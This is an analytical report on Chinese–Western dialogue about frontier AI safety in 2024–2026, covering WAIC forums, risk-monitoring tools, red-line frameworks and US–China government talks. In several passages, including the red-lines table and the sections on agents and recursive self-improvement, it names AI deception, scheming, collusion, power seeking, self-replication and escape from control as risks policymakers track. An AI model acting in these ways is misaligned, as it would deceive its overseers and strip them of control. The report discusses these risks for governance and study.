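Bengio argued that AI's gains are increasingly concentrated in reasoning, programming, scientific research and autonomous action, and that safeguards may not keep up, according to *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026), an article in the Chinese economic newspaper 经济参考报. Tse called for a cycle of seeing the risks clearly, then preventing them systematically, and finally coordinating rules.

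The focus on agents changes what safety testing has to cover. An evaluator can test a chatbot mostly by reading the text it produces. An agent also uses tools and has permission to act within an organisation's systems, so it may give a harmless-looking answer while taking a harmful action. Du Yuejin of Zhejiang University told the newspaper that a fault in the model, data, tools, permissions or business process could set off a chain of failures. In Du's view, regulators who look only at the model will miss much of the danger. According to the article, some specialists also think that a single test before release is no longer enough and that safety work has to continue for as long as an agent runs.

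### The tools and reports released in 2026

王 and 高 counted five releases at the forum. The most substantial was probably version 2.0 of Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks more than 80 models from 16 companies. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An accompanying database lists over 200 benchmarks for measuring such risks.

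The platform gives the forum a common set of test results to discuss, which it lacked in 2024. Concordia AI applies the same tests to many developers' models, so it can compare companies and follow changes over time. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These indices are useful as warnings, but they do not estimate how likely a disaster is. They depend on which benchmarks Concordia AI selects and how it weights them, and a model can do badly on a test without causing harm in use.

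Concordia AI and its partners also published a draft report on emergency response and invited comments. It covers how institutions should respond once a frontier model or system has created a danger, whereas most safety frameworks concentrate on what a developer should do before releasing a model. Concordia AI had co-hosted its private workshop on crisis coordination the year before, and by 2026 the subject was part of the forum's public programme. The idea plausibly moved from the closed meeting to the open one, although this sequence does not prove that the workshop produced the report.

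### Open weights and recursive self-improvement

Concordia AI's summary of the 2026 forum highlights open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones.

Open weights are an especially sensitive subject in Shanghai because many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models and the government promotes openness. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the conference's closing text as published by Jiemian, calls open source a vital route to inclusive development but adds that countries should encourage it "in a responsible manner".

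Western researchers described the dilemma at a separate WAIC forum run by Shanghai AI Laboratory on 17 July. 龙 and 王 (2026) reported in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* that the independent researcher Jeff Wu leaned strongly towards open source because he found it hard to imagine a future in which a powerful AI system was closed and outsiders knew nothing about how it worked. But he conceded that some knowledge becomes dangerous once it spreads widely.

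Sören Mindermann of the University of Cambridge thought the useful question was how to open models. He proposed that developers remove the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from the training data, since knowledge is hard to remove from a model once it has been learned. He also proposed that cloud providers check users' identities and restrict high-risk capabilities to people they can trust.

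The first proposal suits open-weight models better. If a model has never learned something, a user cannot get it by removing the safeguards, though a skilled user with the right data could train the model on it. Identity checks work only while people depend on a cloud provider, and anyone with enough hardware can avoid them by running downloaded weights privately.

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave one of the clearest Chinese statements on recursive self-improvement at WAIC's main forum in 2025. He argued that once AI is in charge of its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April and had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety. The risk depends largely on whether people can still examine each new system before it starts work on the next.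 Open weights add to the risk because a developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release cannot recall the copies.

### CnAISDA's evening dialogue

On 18 July, the evening before Concordia AI's forum, CnAISDA held a closed dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure with three Tsinghua institutes and a think tank, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. Concordia AI was not among the organisers. More than 70 people took part, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They included members of WAIC delegations from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. The American participants were not necessarily officials.

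Yao opened the dialogue by naming three categories of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He argued that countries build trust through open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. Xue Lan then spoke on assessing national AI capabilities, Xu Wei of Tsinghua on safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory on a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is.

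The participants then discussed mutual recognition, under which one country would accept another's safety standards. This would spare developers from repeating tests in every market, but governments would have to trust foreign evaluators and agree on what "safe" means. Tsinghua reports what the Chinese speakers said but no foreign participant's response, so its account does not show whether anyone accepted CnAISDA's proposal.

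### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation at WAIC 2025, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters and no timetable. A year later, representatives of 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the agreement establishing the organisation, WAICO. The United States and Canada were not among them.

WAICO's stated aim is to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries by helping the Global South develop, use and govern the technology. Its founding principles include respect for national sovereignty, and membership is open to every country. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) describes the launch as a sign that Beijing is increasingly comfortable promoting non-Western aims for AI governance. In Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry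 Is Growing Up*, Tse said that China is positioning itself as "an architect of multilateral AI governance".

WAICO is so far better suited to development than to frontier safety. The chair's statement supports human control of AI, limits on what agents may decide, and global crisis mechanisms, but assigns none of these tasks to WAICO. The organisation could still contribute to safety by teaching member governments to evaluate models. It is a poor place to settle disputes between the two countries with the most advanced developers while one of them is not a member.

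### How the three editions differ

Western experts came to all three forums, mostly from universities and think tanks. The 2024 edition had ten speakers from Western institutions, none of them from a frontier developer. Russell and Bengio spoke in 2025, and Nelson and Bengio in 2026. Nelson had worked in the American government but no longer held office. The state broadcaster's report mentions people from leading foreign AI companies at the 2026 forum but names neither them nor their employers, so it is unclear whether a Western frontier developer was represented.

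The UN's role grew more clearly. In 2024 three members of its advisory body spoke, and in 2026 Gill came as the Secretary-General's envoy. Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAIC itself that year, and UN agencies took part in a separate forum Tsinghua ran on 18 July, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

The forum's discussions moved from principles towards operations. Speakers in 2024 debated how much to spend on safety, how to test models and what form international rules should take. The 2026 programme covered monitoring models already in use and responding when agents escape control. Tse also noticed more discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure across WAIC 2026 than before. On these topics, Chinese and Western experts have more concrete work to share, such as test results and incident procedures, but they also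 come closer to information that both governments regard as a matter of national security.

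## Whether the dialogue changed positions on either side

Officials can change what they say about AI risk while developers carry on as before, and both can change for reasons unrelated to expert dialogue. In China, official statements have come much closer since 2024 to the concerns that speakers raised at the forum, but practice has changed less. Documents link some of the change to particular experts and texts, though these links are strongest within research institutions and weaker in bodies closer to the state. Nearly all the Western evidence is American, and it suggests that one alarming AI model changed more minds in government than any meeting did.

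### Red lines, from March 2024 to September 2026

Red lines are a good test of whether the dialogue changed positions because the same few institutions kept returning to them and wrote down what they meant by them. The record starts in Beijing in March 2024, when the scientists at the second IDAIS meeting signed a list of five red lines.

In July 2024, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented the 45-degree law at WAIC and, according to Concordia AI, suggested yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits. That December, the laboratory's paper on the law cited the IDAIS scientists' list. The citation shows that the laboratory's researchers knew the list and wanted to build on it, but not that Zhou got the idea from it.

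The next step was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the laboratory and Concordia AI released at WAIC in July 2025. It guides developers of general-purpose models through identifying severe risks, setting thresholds, analysing, evaluating and reducing the risks, and assigning responsibility. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators in seven areas, and most of the scientists' red lines have a close counterpart in it. In a companion report, researchers tested 18 leading models against the framework's red lines and indicators.

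| IDAIS red line, March 2024 | Closest area in the July 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Self-replication; uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development |
| Power seeking | No direct counterpart |
| Help with weapons | Biological and chemical risks |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence |
| Deception | Strategic deception and scheming |
| No direct counterpart | Persuasion and manipulation; collusion |

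Besides this overlap, the evidence for a link is that the same laboratory was behind both the law and the framework. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, describes it as a concrete follow-up to Zhou's idea, but has an interest in saying so. It also says that the framework resembles those of developers elsewhere, and Anthropic had presented one of these at Concordia AI's Hong Kong event in 2023. Contact with foreign experts therefore probably shaped the framework, but company policies may have mattered as much as IDAIS did.

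Any influence the laboratory had on the state is harder to document. At WAIC 2025, Huo Fupeng of the economic planning agency cited the 45-degree law as a leading domestic example of frontier safety thinking, so at least one official knew the laboratory's work. That September, the standards committee TC260, which works under China's internet regulator, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Despite the similar name, this is a separate document that sets out risks and remedies to guide technical standards. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan recalled that it gave misuse and loss of control more prominence than the 2024 version did.

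The only link between version 2.0 and the laboratory's framework is that the framework came first, and TC260 had presumably begun drafting version 2.0 before July. Observers also disagree about how much of version 2.0 was new. Sheehan found the 2024 version very light on such risks, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credited it with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". If Concordia AI is right, the state's drafters were writing about these risks well before the laboratory published its framework.

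In early 2026, China created a working group on technical standards for AI safety and put Zhou, who had proposed red lines at WAIC, in charge. TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2026. In the same month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Zhou's position gives the laboratory's ideas a more direct route into official texts, but whether any of the wording came through him is unknown.

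### Xi's speech and its readers

Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of his WAIC keynote on 17 July 2026 to safety. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a complaint about American restrictions.

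The ministry's English account contains neither "red lines" nor "loss of control", but Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina that Xi did use the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*. He had used it in January about future technologies in general, and this was his first known use of it about AI specifically.

Arcesati nevertheless doubts that China's leaders share Western researchers' worries about alignment. In Chinese policy, "control" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's top theory journal published an essay that included preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI as part of human control. That concern is much broader than whether developers can control a model.

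The best evidence against Arcesati's reading is Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design, as Arcesati acknowledges. Kristy Loke, writing in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), thinks the distinction overlaps with Western concerns about misalignment and misuse, even if the language differs. The phrase is too short to settle the matter, and Chinese officials have not yet explained which risks they consider inherent.

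Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group has a simpler explanation for the timing. While Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. The problem is closer now that the models are approaching the frontier. On this account, the shift would have come without any dialogue. Lu also thinks Beijing needs to engage with foreign concerns if it wants to be a credible global leader. Dialogue could play a modest role here, since it is one way Chinese officials learn what those concerns are.

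Other contributors put more weight on the Global South. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina sees WAIC as an open effort to win friends outside the West. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees WAICO as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. If they are right, the talk of safety is partly meant to promote China and its AI abroad. But Schaefer also expects stricter testing before release and tighter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. Those measures would burden the companies, which would suggest that the talk of safety is more than promotion.

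Sheehan, who follows the domestic debate closely, attributes the change in China largely to the technology itself, but also to groups within China that kept raising the issue until leaders paid attention. In September 2025 he asked people involved in version 2.0 of the TC260 framework what the new passages on safety meant. They said safety was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical of experts' influence, arguing that many academic debates have had little effect on policymaking.

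In a May 2026 essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's most respected foreign policy think tanks, cited Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* to argue that managing AI risk had become a global issue. It also warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises the essay. A published report is easier to cite than a private conversation, so citations will tend to understate what closed meetings achieve.

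### What Chinese developers do

By July 2025, 22 companies had signed CAICT's voluntary commitments, which include setting up safety teams, testing their models and being transparent about them. CAICT has also published summaries of 43 common ways to carry out the commitments. But Concordia AI found these summaries generic, with little detail about any individual company, so an outsider cannot tell which company has done what.

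Two American visitors came back from WAIC 2026 with different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society found that frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. His contacts close to the regulators said "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. His colleague Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution" since 2025 and described a growing network in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for.

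These accounts are compatible, because Graylin was mostly describing commercial developers, while Triolo was mostly describing safety institutions. The main question is whether the institutions can influence the developers. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has legal authority to demand a company's model before release. The laboratory also builds models that compete with those it might judge. Sheehan said in May 2026 that Chinese developers' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near" the American level. He thought this was partly because they already spend so much effort complying with Chinese regulations.

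Concern about loss of control has been limited even within the state's research system. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

Chinese AI companies showed some signs of change in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI's newsletters reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, curbs on cyber offence in the Kimi models and a new safety department at ByteDance. These are changes in practice, but fear of cyberattacks and pressure from regulators could explain them just as well as dialogue could.

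### Western views of China

Some Western safety researchers have become more hopeful about China. Triolo reports that one leading researcher joked at WAIC that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". In the same month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements. Some date from autumn 2023, before the forum existed. In October 2023, for example, the Foreign Ministry supported discussing an international institution under the UN to govern AI. Part of the change may therefore be that Western readers started to notice what Chinese officials were already saying.

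American developers show less sign of having changed their position. DigiChina notes that before WAIC 2026 they were again emphasising the risks of China's rise in AI.

The Trump administration changed its mind about holding talks, but apparently not because of anything Chinese experts said. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at the National Security Council under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that senior Trump officials at first mocked AI safety. He attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose cyber capabilities convinced the administration that the danger was real and present. Gewirtz also said that Chinese officials had initially rebuffed Biden's team on AI safety, then agreed to discuss it once they saw that the world expected them to and that they would give up little by doing so. American officials' persistence may have helped, though Gewirtz was unsure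 whether they "wore them down or won them over".

### The official dialogue of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, about four months after the agreement, as part of a round of trade consultations. That setting may make it easier for either side to exchange safety measures for economic concessions.

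The two leaders met again in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next AI talks by November. The Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The governments also used different names for the subject, with the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing an "AI" one (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

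On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Without those details, the channel is mostly a commitment to respond when the other side makes contact.

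*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The agreement he described covers far more decisions than the two governments' 2024 agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from giving the order to watching a screen.

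### Whether experts prepared the official talks

The incident channel is the idea most likely to have passed from experts to governments. In July 2025, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy co-hosted the closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. On 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (3 September 2026), Xiao proposed starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. The governments announced their channel three weeks later.

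The sequence of events suggests that the workshop may have influenced officials, but hotlines between rival powers have been a familiar idea since the Cold War, so officials could have thought of one without it. In May, Sheehan had the impression that the American side was pushing to put AI on the agenda. No negotiator appears to have publicly credited the expert meetings.

Xiao comes closest to giving a participant's account. She writes that experts are already discussing many of the technical issues at IDAIS and in a growing number of Track 2 dialogues, and that the main obstacles are political. If she is right, expert talks may have prepared material that governments can use once they decide to talk, without having much influence on that decision.

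There appears to be no published formal evaluation of Track 2 dialogue on AI, so the available judgements come from people close to the meetings. Xiao wrote an opinion essay. Graylin and Triolo relied on conversations and observation at one conference. Tanner and colleagues summarised an anonymous discussion in July 2026, whose participants thought views on AI risk were converging across international forums, partly because of the major scientific reports. None of these methods can separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of more powerful models. Researchers could learn more by asking officials which proposals reached them, or by comparing drafts of a standard from before and after a meeting.

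### Objections to the dialogue

Critics can reasonably complain that the same people keep meeting. Graylin's findings support them, since years of expert statements about loss of control have had little visible effect on the priorities of Chinese commercial laboratories. But regular participants can gain influence over time. Zhou was a professor when he spoke at Concordia AI's Hong Kong event in 2023 and now leads a national standards group. Graylin's Chinese contacts also complained that AI diplomacy has no Henry Kissinger, someone with standing on both sides, and that standing would be hard to acquire without years of repeated meetings. The organisers also have only partial control over who can meet. Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly, and recommends meeting online or in third countries.

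A second worry is that Beijing uses dialogue for publicity. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that China will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes the related fear that Beijing will use engagement as "performative cover" for complaints about those controls. It concedes that this may be true, but notes that China has become more attentive to AI risk since the Biden years.

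Graylin accepts the sceptics' view of Beijing's motives but thinks an arrangement is worthwhile if it improves on the status quo and gives each side something new to check. He cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries. By that standard, a shared vocabulary for AI incidents or a jointly recognised set of tests would be useful even if Beijing agreed to it for show. A general declaration about human control would not be, because neither side could check it.

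The objection about leaked know-how is strongest on testing for dangerous capabilities, where dialogue is also most useful. Sheehan concedes that learning to test a model for a dangerous capability may indirectly help a developer build that capability. He would therefore share fairly high-level information about testing and leave each country to test its own models. He thinks the United States would benefit, because dangerous Chinese models matter to Americans even if they are less advanced, and Chinese developers currently test for frontier risks much less. Information also flows in the other direction. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Beijing may well have noticed this too. Arcesati thinks growing anxiety about leaks of Chinese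 technology could be one reason Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models.
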